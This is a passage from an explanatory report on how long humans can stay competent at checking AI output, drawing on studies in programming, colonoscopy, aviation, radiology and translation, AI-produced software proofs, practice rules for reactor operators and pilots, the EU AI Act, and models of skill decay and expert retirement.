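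### Thinking of the right test

An observable outcome helps reviewers only if they think to look for it. In one task that Dissanayake and colleagues gave their 36 programmers, the agent's function for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

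The researchers recorded participants' screens and eye movements, along with what they typed, ran and asked the agent. They used these records to work out how far each participant got. The table covers the 43 cases, out of 71, in which the hidden error survived.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
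| Examined a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not see what it meant | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the error. Only four of the failures came from being unable to repair the code. This pattern supports the view that doing the work prepares people to check it. A programmer who writes the function by hand has to decide what a refund does to the total, and so thinks of refunds even if no one mentions them.

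The experiment also gives the other side some support. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants were no more likely to carry out extra checks, but they recognised 54% of the hidden errors, up from 31%. They had not practised writing code in between. Some of the ability to check, such as knowing that a passed test proves little, may therefore be quick to teach.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI about when they stop examining its work. People said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the AI had been right several times in a row. One user examined the output at first, then stopped after deciding it was good. Some cut back deliberately, while others didn't notice they had until an obvious failure, such as a citation of a nonexistent article. Cutting back can be sensible when mistakes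 do little harm, but it means that users of a reliable AI get less practice at checking.

Participants in the main experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time the repair took. Participants who fixed the error also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily pick the wrong ones.

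### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A proof can cover every possible input, so nobody has to think of the one that causes a failure. Until recently, writing such proofs for ordinary software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with researchers at the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

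The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs while a tool detects any crashes. Each test implies that no input should make a particular part of the library crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted the tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody needs to read those lines or trust Claude.

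The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 starting points within the libraries, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

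People must still judge whether that is the property they need, because a compression library could satisfy it and return the wrong file every time. They must also judge whether the tests reach the parts of the library that matter, and whether the model behaves like the real machine. Claude proved something closer to correctness for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a format for compressed data, by showing that the code follows the published specification. Someone then has to confirm that the formal specification means the same as the English one.

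Errors that break an unwritten rule are the most likely to survive. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's software might apply the same discount twice without crashing. A proof could rule this out, but only after somebody had realised that they needed to check for it.

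Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in this claim. But Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, also points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

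The work left for people depends on the length of the theorem's statement, not its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can quickly compare that line with its formal version, but verifying the original 129-page proof took months.

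Software usually needs a much longer statement. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a complete cryptographic protocol, they may have to read a thousand lines of formal code. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original research paper by hand, and made it easier again by having Claude set the formal code beside the English.

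Proof therefore makes it less important that reviewers can still write code, but they have to know what the program should do in enough detail to notice a missing condition. Sumner knew this about Bun from writing the first version, and it is unclear how later reviewers would learn it.

### When experts are the only standard

Sometimes a checker has no outcome to observe, nothing to prove and no source to compare the work with. This is usually true when choosing which research to pursue, because the results arrive long after the decision. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between AI safety research proposals as well as experienced researchers can.

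An AI model wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each group of them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers were strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so this model may have done little better than guessing. Most models scored close to chance. In Sarah Wang's rerun in November 2026, two newer models also scored near chance and one scored below it.

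The researchers often disagreed about the proposals, which is a problem for any forecast of checking ability. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% for confident judgements made after discussion, and to 77% for pairs with a wide gap in scores, which are unusually clear cases. Among the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. An organisation cannot require its staff to catch nine in ten bad proposals if its best people do not agree on which ones are bad. It would also struggle to notice a decline in their judgement, because it has no agreed answers to compare it with.

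It could create one by carrying out some of the proposals and seeing which succeed, but that is slow and expensive. Using past projects with known results would be cheaper, provided the people taking the test had not heard the results.

Good presentation makes weak proposals harder to spot. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts reviewed AI-written research proposals alongside papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI's proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts could still tell the difference on average, but a reviewer who has come to rely on polish as a sign of quality would do worse.

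### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Better AI can make reviewers less effective even if their skills stay the same. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If the company switches to a newer AI that makes far fewer obvious errors but nearly as many subtle ones, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of all its errors.

| Per 1,000 changes | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
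| Obvious errors | 40 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 8 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 40 (80%) | 5 (50%) |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 10 | 5 |

In this invented example, the competence window depends on how the company words its standard. If reviewers must catch three-quarters of errors, the window closed the day the new AI arrived, but if the standard allows up to ten missed errors per 1,000 changes, the company is safer than before. However, companies tend to give a better AI more work. If the number of changes triples, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, the reviewer misses 15 errors in the time it used to take to miss ten.

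The example assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert. The older AI made an error in one change in 20, and the newer one makes an error in one in 100. Rare errors are easier to miss, so the reviewer would probably catch fewer than half of them.

Real errors differ in difficulty at least as much as those in the example. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants corrected one hidden error 75% of the time and another 8%. A newer system's errors can also be harder to correct, as they were for the translation students who worked on Google's drafts.

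More capable AI also takes on work its reviewers know less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied too much on an agent when using it to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Such developers also tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and that an agent will do what its plan describes. These shortcuts work better in a field the developer knows, because the developer is more likely to notice when a plan is wrong.

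Anthropic has warned that if models wrote millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, it could become very difficult to tell whether the models were acting as intended. In that extreme case, retraining reviewers to their old standard would not help much. They would need simpler code, proofs or help from another AI.

### Help from a second AI

A second AI can already find errors that experts miss. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency project Zcash disclosed that its code for preventing people from spending the same coin twice lacked a necessary condition, so an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit money. According to Axiom, which develops cryptographic proof software, the flaw had survived four years of testing and audits. A security researcher then found it with an Anthropic model. One success does not show how often such reviews fail, and a human expert still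 chose what the model should examine.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many of the newest models' errors experts catch both alone and with a second AI. The closest measurement is Sarti and colleagues' test with translators, who fixed more of the planted errors when highlights marked doubtful passages. The translators may also have come to depend somewhat on the highlights, since half the users of one tool missed an error that it had failed to mark.

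How much a second AI adds depends on which errors it misses. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50% of all errors and the second AI flags 70% of all errors. If their misses are unrelated and the reviewer keeps looking as carefully as before, together they will catch 85%. If the reviewer looks only at what the AI flags, the two will catch at most 70%, and the reviewer will get no practice at finding the errors the AI misses.

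A second copy of the same AI may well miss the same problems as the first. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study asked the agent that had written the code to look for unusual cases or write its own tests. This can work if the user understands what the tests leave out. If the agent wrote a function that doesn't account for refunds, its tests may not cover them either. *rTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in AI research agents, which could propose useful experiments but were worse at judging their own proposals.

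Using a different company's model would probably reduce the overlap, but both models may have learned from much of the same text and code. An organisation can measure the overlap by planting errors and counting how many both models miss. It should also test its reviewers with the second AI switched off, since they may have stopped looking for errors it does not flag.

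## Rules that require practice without automation

Nuclear plants and airlines relied on automation long before AI could read scans or write code, and their regulators require operators and pilots to have practised recently. If occasional practice slows the loss of skill as much as Tatel found, similar rules could keep people who check AI competent for longer. But the US rules mostly count shifts and landings, which operators and pilots can complete while automation does much of the work.

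### Reactor operators

*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires an operator at a US nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties. The minimum is about a ninth of full-time work, and an operator could go more than five months without a shift by working the first quarter's shifts in the first week of January and the second quarter's in the last week of June.

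The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a shift if the operator holds a crew position that requires a licence, carries out its duties and is responsible for them. The definition does not require the operator to control anything by hand, and it does not exclude shifts on which AI helps. Eight hours spent watching a plant run steadily under automatic control count in full, although Bainbridge's argument implies that such a shift does little to preserve the skill of taking over from the automation.

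Compulsory exercises fill part of this gap. Every year, operators must practise tasks such as starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling the water supply by hand, and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years, they must also practise handling a faulty automatic control system and a failed nuclear instrument. Those two exercises come closest to checking an AI's work, because the operator must recognise that the machine or the reading is wrong. Operators can do most of these exercises on a simulator, and the NRC can approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of what operators need to learn. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years.

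The regulation gives no evidence for the number of shifts, such as measurements of how fast operators lose skill. The NRC evidently adjusts the minimum to the plant, since operators of research reactors and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter. Plants must keep each operator's examination answers and test evaluations until the licence comes up for renewal, normally after six years. A researcher could use these records to compare operators who barely meet the minimum with those who work full time, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

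The requirements may change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor rules that would make licensing control-room staff more flexible (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Airline pilots

eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires a US airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This period moves forward every day, so pilots, unlike reactor operators, cannot time their work to leave a gap of more than 90 days. Landings in an approved simulator count. Pilots who fall short must make three take-offs and landings supervised by a check pilot, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure. According to Flying's *Comparing Currency*, airlines have always routinely used simulators for this.

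*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, offers pilots as a model for other professions because they "must regularly fly without autopilot". The 90-day rule contains no such requirement, although the FAA has encouraged hand-flying since 2013 and pilots do some of it in simulator training. eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, which covers smaller commercial operators such as charter companies, is slightly stricter because it requires the pilot in command to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". That prevents a pilot from claiming a landing that a colleague flew, but it does not mention the autopilot. Automatic take-off, which Embraer has developed for the E195-E2, would make this omission matter more. Unless the FAA changed the rule, a pilot could perhaps meet the take-off half of it by supervising the aircraft as it took off.

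The airline rule gives no evidence for its numbers either, and simulator results suggest that three landings in 90 days are too few to keep a pilot proficient at hand-flying. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested were landing about ten times every 90 days, roughly three times the minimum. Yet seven of the 27 strayed outside the limits of a licence test when they had to land by hand. Lack of practice may not explain all of their errors, but meeting the minimum did not prevent them.

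Landings also give little practice at the tasks that pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues found hardest, such as keeping track of the route without a computer or working out which instrument was wrong. A profession that copied the airline rule would have to decide which skills people lose first and count how often they practice them.

### Mammography readers

The United States and Britain both set a minimum number of mammograms for the people who read them, and the British minimum is much higher. But the number of images someone has read is a poor measure of how often they searched one without help. Lehman and colleagues' study included American radiologists who used detection software for at least 93% of their mammograms. Under a rule that counts every mammogram, these radiologists would qualify as fully practised even if they seldom read one unaided.

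AI could also make a count misleading in the opposite direction. In the earlier example based on the Swedish trial, a radiologist read little more than half as many scans but saw almost as many cancers. A minimum number of readings would account for the drop in normal scans, but not for the AI having already marked most of the cancers. The marking probably matters more for the radiologist's ability to find cancers the AI misses. A screening programme could address this by counting unaided readings separately.

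Comparing busy readers with less busy ones would be a weak basis for any particular minimum, because good readers may take on more work. Following readers whose workload changes for outside reasons, such as the introduction of AI, would provide better evidence.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets no equivalent minimum. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without an automated component.

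A hospital could therefore appoint a well-qualified radiologist as overseer, never test that person again, and comply with both articles without knowing whether the radiologist was still competent three years later. Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding definition of oversight. It judges effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an organisation could not meet it by citing a qualification alone.

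A single law could hardly set the same number of practice hours for hospitals, employers and border police. It could require each organisation to state which errors its overseers must catch, then test the overseers at fixed intervals, both with the AI off and with deliberately planted errors. European data-protection law may offer a precedent. It restricts decisions made solely by machines, and according to the World Economic Forum article, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. Regulators could interpret "competence" in Article 26 the same way.

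The Act's duties on most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

### Why employers may stop paying for practice

Gan and Gan show why an employer may not maintain its staff's skills without a rule, even if it foresees the loss of those skills and suffers when staff miss errors. As an automated checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker is working, so practice is no longer worthwhile for the employer.

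In an invented example, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It pays for no routine practice, so it catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% in normal times and 75.0% when the checker fails, because its staff have stayed in practice. Requiring the first organisation to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15%. The second organisation already exceeds that requirement, so its costs would not change.

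The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the incentive is plausible. The organisations in the example bear all the harm from their errors. A company that can pass some of that harm on to patients or customers would have even less reason to pay for practice, so a rule would matter more there.

### How often people need to practise

Two proposals go further than the existing rules by requiring work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work, as well as periodic retraining even for experts. The World Economic Forum article argues that employers should make such practice compulsory instead of relying on each person's good intentions. Neither proposal specifies how often people should practise.

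The table gives a rough estimate, based on Tatel's results, of how far an average person's skill would have fallen just before the next refresher. It assumes that a refresher restores the skill completely and that the loss then starts again at the average rate for accuracy.

| Time between refreshers | Loss in standard deviations | Share of newly trained people this person would still outperform |
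|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.49 | 31% |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 24% |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 12% |

Practising every three months instead of once a year cuts the largest loss by more than half, but a substantial loss remains because part of the decline happens very early. As with Tatel's other estimates, these figures may be too high for experienced specialists and too low for visual search. Gan and Gan also cite a 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues, which found that how long people in safety-critical jobs keep a skill depends on their initial training, their practice since and the complexity of the task. A single practice interval is therefore unlikely to suit every profession.

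The content of the refresher also matters. In Casner and colleagues' study, courses on puzzling instrument readings made no visible difference to the pilots. The US soldiers who did far better than predicted after six months, by contrast, had repeated the actual tasks.

### The cost to patients

Practising without AI can harm the people whose cases are used for practice. In the pooled colonoscopy trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points. If a hospital switched the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find no adenomas in about eight patients who would have had at least one found with AI. The harm might be small because most of these adenomas would be tiny, but the hospital would find it hard to explain to those patients.

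The benefit of this practice may not outweigh the harm. Suppose the six-point fall in the Polish study was real and that switching off the AI for one patient in ten would prevent it completely. The AI would still have to fail in about 130 of every 1,000 colonoscopies before the practice prevented as many missed detections as it caused. A system that failed so often would give doctors plenty of practice anyway. The Polish doctors also performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if AI did cause the fall, switching it off for one patient in ten would probably not prevent it.

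This calculation leaves out polyps that doctors find because they notice something the AI missed. If practice helps with those, it could benefit patients every day, not just when the system fails. No one has measured that benefit. How much patients lose when the AI is off also depends on the doctor. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would have lost little.

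If the Swedish mammography screening programme worked without AI to the old standard, it would have to return to two readers for every scan, and it would still find fewer cancers than with AI.

### Practising without the cost

Radiologists can avoid this harm by practising on old scans with known outcomes. Gan and Gan argue that an organisation doesn't have to keep every task that taught people a skill, if exercises can replace the task. They cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, in which medical simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills.

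Old scans can also provide practice that routine work no longer does. A set of 100 old scans that included ten cancers missed by the AI would show a radiologist as many such cancers as 9,000 low-risk scans in the earlier mammography example. But radiologists who know that a set contains many cancers will look harder than usual, so the set would not teach them to stay alert when cancers are rare. Exercises are also limited to the kinds of error someone has already thought of or encountered. Gan and Gan warn against judging a programme by the number of hours people spend on it, because only a test can show whether they have kept the skill.

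Another option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it keeps the AI from influencing the person's first opinion and leaves a record that can be checked later. The patient still gets the benefit of the AI. If the British mammography readers in Taib's study had recorded their own findings first and kept to them, they might have caught many of the cancers they missed with the AI on. However, radiologists may search less carefully when they know the AI's answer is coming, and people can still abandon a correct first opinion when the AI disagrees.

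An independent first reading takes time, though a programme that has replaced its second reader with AI could keep most of its savings. Independent reading is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, where the AI marks polyps as the camera passes them, so a doctor would have to examine each stretch of bowel twice, first without the marks and then with them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so employers might struggle to sustain the practice if it were voluntary.

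Programmers can practise on live projects without putting unfinished or faulty code in front of users. A reviewer could list the ways a change might go wrong before opening the AI's version. This would give the reviewer practice in thinking of the right thing to test, the step at which most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed. Less often, an engineer could write a change by hand that the AI has already completed, then compare the two. The main drawback would be the time this takes the engineer.

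Employers would have to allow time for practice without automation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking, and such targets would discourage practice too. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, an engineer who spent a day rewriting a finished change by hand would have had no new pull request to submit for that work.

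## How long competent human checking could last

The rate at which checking ability declines determines how often reviewers need to practise and when their successors must start training. The table shows what the main studies in five professions contribute to an estimate of that rate.

| Profession | What researchers measured | Over what time | What they found | Strength as evidence on skill loss | What is missing |
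|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found a growth | 3 months in Poland, about 10 months in Norway, 3 years in Japan | Fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in Poland; no significant change among experienced doctors in Norway (28.3% to 27.2%); no decline in Japan | Moderate: doctors' results over time, but no comparison group that never used AI | How often doctors find growths the AI misses |
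| Airline flying | Hand-flying, navigation and fault-finding in a simulator | One session per pilot | Steering mostly intact, navigation and diagnosis weaker; pilots with more recent practice flew better | Weak: no earlier scores for the same pilots | A rate of loss |
| Radiology | Cancers that the AI had missed, read without AI and then with it | Six weeks | Readers found 71% without AI and 39% with it | Good for automation bias, none for skill loss | Unaided reading before and after years of AI use |
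| Translation | Planted errors corrected in machine drafts | One experiment | Translators without highlights corrected 44% | None: no earlier scores | The same translators before and after years of post-editing |
| Programming | Knowledge of a new library; hidden errors corrected in AI-written code | One session each | Quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without; 39% of hidden errors corrected | Strong for failure to form skill, none for skill loss | Experienced programmers before and after they stop writing code |

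Only the colonoscopy studies measured whether experienced people's unaided work changed over time, and even they have limits. Pedersen and colleagues planned their Norwegian trial to detect a difference of five percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller loss. The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed only about a quarter of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy at the hospital. In the other four professions, a poor score may reflect lost skill, or the same people might have scored as poorly 20 years ago.

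### Why professions may differ

The most obvious reason to expect different rates of skill loss is that some professionals still get more practice than others. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of code changes by April 2026, while post-editing machine translations made up less than a quarter of British translators' work. On this basis, programmers should lose skill much sooner than translators. But practice does not explain the colonoscopy results, because the Polish doctors still practiced more than the Norwegians and yet appear to have lost more skill.

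Feedback may also affect how long people stay competent at checking. A pilot who drifts off speed can see it on an instrument within seconds, and the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment did worst when the researchers falsified that feedback. A doctor who overlooks a polyp usually never finds out. Programmers get quick feedback when a test fails but none when a fault passes every test, which is the kind of fault a human reviewer is there to catch.

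The type of skill probably explains some of the variation within aviation, where steering held up better than navigation and diagnosis. Reviewing code relies on knowledge and reasoning, so it resembles the tasks the pilots found hard. Finding a polyp is mostly visual search, which Tatel's estimates of skill loss exclude.

Required tests can limit a loss of skill by revealing it. Airline pilots and reactor operators must pass them regularly, but most employers of translators and programmers don't have to test them. A test protects only the skills it covers, though. Ebbatson's examiners rated 22% of the pilots as notably weak at hand-flying, even though all the pilots had just passed their licence check.

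Programmers who review code they no longer write seem the most exposed of the five groups. They get little practice at writing code, the skill depends heavily on knowledge, hidden faults can take months to appear, and no regulator tests these programmers. This is an inference from other professions, not a finding. But automated tests and formal proofs may reduce what programmers need to catch themselves.

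### Extrapolating from the Polish study

A simple extrapolation from the Polish result, the only measured fall, assumes that doctors would keep losing the same fraction of their unaided detection rate every quarter. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in roughly a quarter of a year, so they kept 79% of it. If that continued, the rate after n quarters would be 28.4% × 0.79ⁿ. It would halve in just under nine months and fall below 2% within three years.

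That forecast is hard to believe. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies both before and after the AI arrived. To reach a rate below 2%, they would have to start overlooking large growths too, and Budzyń and colleagues found no sign of that. The Japanese doctors also worked with AI for three years without a decline.

An early drop that levels off fits the same two measurements. For example, doctors might lose six points in the first quarter, and then in each later quarter a third of what they lost in the one before.

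| Time since AI arrived | Unaided rate if the same fraction is lost every quarter | Unaided rate if the loss levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 months | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 9 months | 13.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 months | 11.0% | 19.5% |
| 3 years | 1.6% | 19.4% |

If the loss levels off, the rate never halves, and the competence window depends heavily on the standard. A hospital's doctors would fall below a standard of 20% after about seven months but would never fall below one of 19%. If the loss compounds, lowering the standard from 20% to 19% delays the date they fall below it by less than a month.

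The Polish data include too few colonoscopies to distinguish the two curves. Splitting the second period in half would give two groups of about 324 colonoscopies each. If the loss compounds, the groups should differ by about 2.5 points, but chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

Even if the compounding curve were correct, the date would be very uncertain. The confidence interval for the fall measured in Poland runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the halving time could be anywhere from four and a half months to three years.

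The forecast date also differs between the women and men in the study. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Extending those falls gives a halving time of four months for the women and nearly 18 months for the men. Because both groups ended at the same rate, the difference looks more like regression to the mean, or some change at the centres where the women worked, than evidence that women forget four times as fast.

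The same method gives a very different answer for Norway, where the experienced doctors' rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2% between periods averaging just under ten months apart. If the rate kept falling by the same proportion, it would halve in about 14 years. But the result is also consistent with no loss, and with a fall large enough to halve the rate in under three years.

Published studies therefore support estimates from a few months to indefinitely for how long competent human checking could last. A forecast for one hospital would need at least three measurements of its own doctors' checking ability over time, because two can't show whether a decline is speeding up or leveling off.

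### Retirement and recruitment

A profession also loses checking ability when experts leave. If careers last 35 years, experts' ages are evenly spread and nobody trains new experts, about 3% of the original group retires each year. Half are gone after 17 or 18 years and all after 35.

How fast a profession loses its experts depends on their ages. If all of them were in the second half of their careers, half would retire in under nine years. Some may also leave before retirement. In Bowker and Rodrigues's survey, 29.4% of the Quebec translators who responded were thinking of leaving because of AI. If that share of a profession left, it would lose as many people at once as it normally loses to retirement in ten years.

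A headcount may not show that an employer is losing expertise because beginners have stopped learning. Suppose a reviewer needs ten years' experience to count as an expert, and an employer whose staff are spread evenly across a 35-year career stops hiring. If the junior staff keep learning, they replace the experts who retire, so the number of experts stays the same for ten years and halves after 22.5 years. If AI does the work from which the juniors would have learned, none of them becomes an expert, so the number starts to fall immediately and halves after 12.5 years. The employer would have the same number of staff in both cases.

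Retirement is slow and fairly easy to predict, because employers know how old their staff are. It determines how long competent human checking can last only if individual experts keep most of their skill.

### An illustrative calculation

The example below combines retirement with individual loss. Apart from the length of a career, its numbers are invented.

A hypothetical organisation has 100 expert reviewers, with ages spread evenly, and trains no new ones. It needs at least 60 who can pass a test of finding planted errors. When AI takes over the routine work, the average reviewer scores 1.5 standard deviations above the pass mark, so 93 of them would pass. After t years, the number of qualified reviewers is 100 × (1 − t/35) × p, where 1 − t/35 is the share who have not yet retired and p is the share of those remaining who would still pass.

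| Years since AI took over | No individual loss | Loss of 0.5 standard deviations over two years, then none | Loss of 0.25 standard deviations every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 2 | 88 | 79 | 79 |
| 5 | 80 | 72 | 51 |
| 10 | 67 | 60 | 11 |
| 15 | 53 | 48 | 1 |
| Window closes after | 12.5 years | 10 years | 4 years |

If an organisation tested its staff after two years and found 79 qualified reviewers, it could not tell whether competent checking would last eight more years or two. If the loss continues, the organisation loses many more reviewers to fading skill than to retirement. By the fifth year, 14 have retired and another 34 are still at work but can no longer pass the test.

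The difference matters more because replacements take time to train. If training takes five years, an organisation whose reviewers lose no skill can wait more than seven years after the AI takes over before it starts training replacements, while one whose reviewers lose skill at a steady rate needs to start almost a year before the AI takes over.

The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount, that those who retire are no better or worse than those who stay, and that the test never changes. If the AI's errors became harder to spot, the pass mark would have to rise and every window would be shorter. Hiring trained reviewers from elsewhere would lengthen one organisation's window, but not the window for a profession that had stopped training them.

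### Why a better checker can weaken its human backup

Employers also affect how fast professionals lose checking skill by deciding how much practice to pay for. In Gan and Gan's model, an employer has less reason to pay for practice as its automated checker improves, even though the checker still sometimes fails.

Gan and Gan measure how well a reviewer, a checker or both together can separate faulty work from sound work, using a standard score called d′ ("d-prime"). To calculate it, a tester converts the share of errors caught and the share of sound work wrongly flagged into positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Someone who catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work has a d′ of 1.645.

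The squares of these scores add up when the sources of evidence are independent:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, 0.25 in the illustration, is what people could manage without special training. Human skill is what training and practice add to that baseline. The checker's term drops to zero when the checker fails.

The formula explains why skill becomes less valuable as the checker improves. For reviewers with a skill of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, raising their skill to 2 increases detection from 30% to 44% without a checker. The same improvement increases detection from 59% to 68% with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and from 99.4% to 99.6% with a strong one that contributes 16. The extra training costs the employer the same in each case, but it adds almost nothing to detection while the strong checker works.

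Gan and Gan then let three organisations choose how much practice and training to pay for. Each bears the full cost of its errors and knows that skill will fade. The table shows where each ends up after its checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when that checker then fails.

| | Weak checker | Intermediate checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
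| Human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After five periods without it | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After ten periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

When a failure starts, the organisation with the strong checker catches barely more errors than untrained people would. It starts rebuilding its skill immediately and recovers most of it within ten periods, so the danger is greatest at the beginning. But a failure in this example lasts about eight periods on average, long enough for many errors to get through.

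Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An employer that cares only about the total should prefer the strong checker, but one that must be safe when the checker fails needs to keep more skill than the lowest-cost plan provides.

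If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm from its errors, it keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and it catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

An employer's decision about training depends on how long the checker's failures last as well as how often they happen. Suppose the checker is down a fifth of the time. If failures are independent from one period to the next, a failure today gives the employer no reason to train more, because the training will take effect only next period. If failures tend to persist, training that starts during one can still help before it ends. An employer therefore cannot use the checker's average uptime to judge its own preparedness.

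During a failure, an organisation can also make up for missing skill by accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the strong checker let its reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% at the start of a failure. This works only if someone has time to handle four times as many false alarms.

### What the model assumes

Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. They assume skill falls by 15% per period without practice or training, and a period has no fixed length. The drop from 75.0% to 21.5% is therefore not a forecast for any profession.

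The main result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes, meaning that improving either one makes the other less useful. This holds throughout the model when the allowed false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Below that, a better checker can make human skill more valuable, but only while the two together catch fewer than half of the errors. Outside the model, some tools may make expertise more useful because only an expert can interpret their output.

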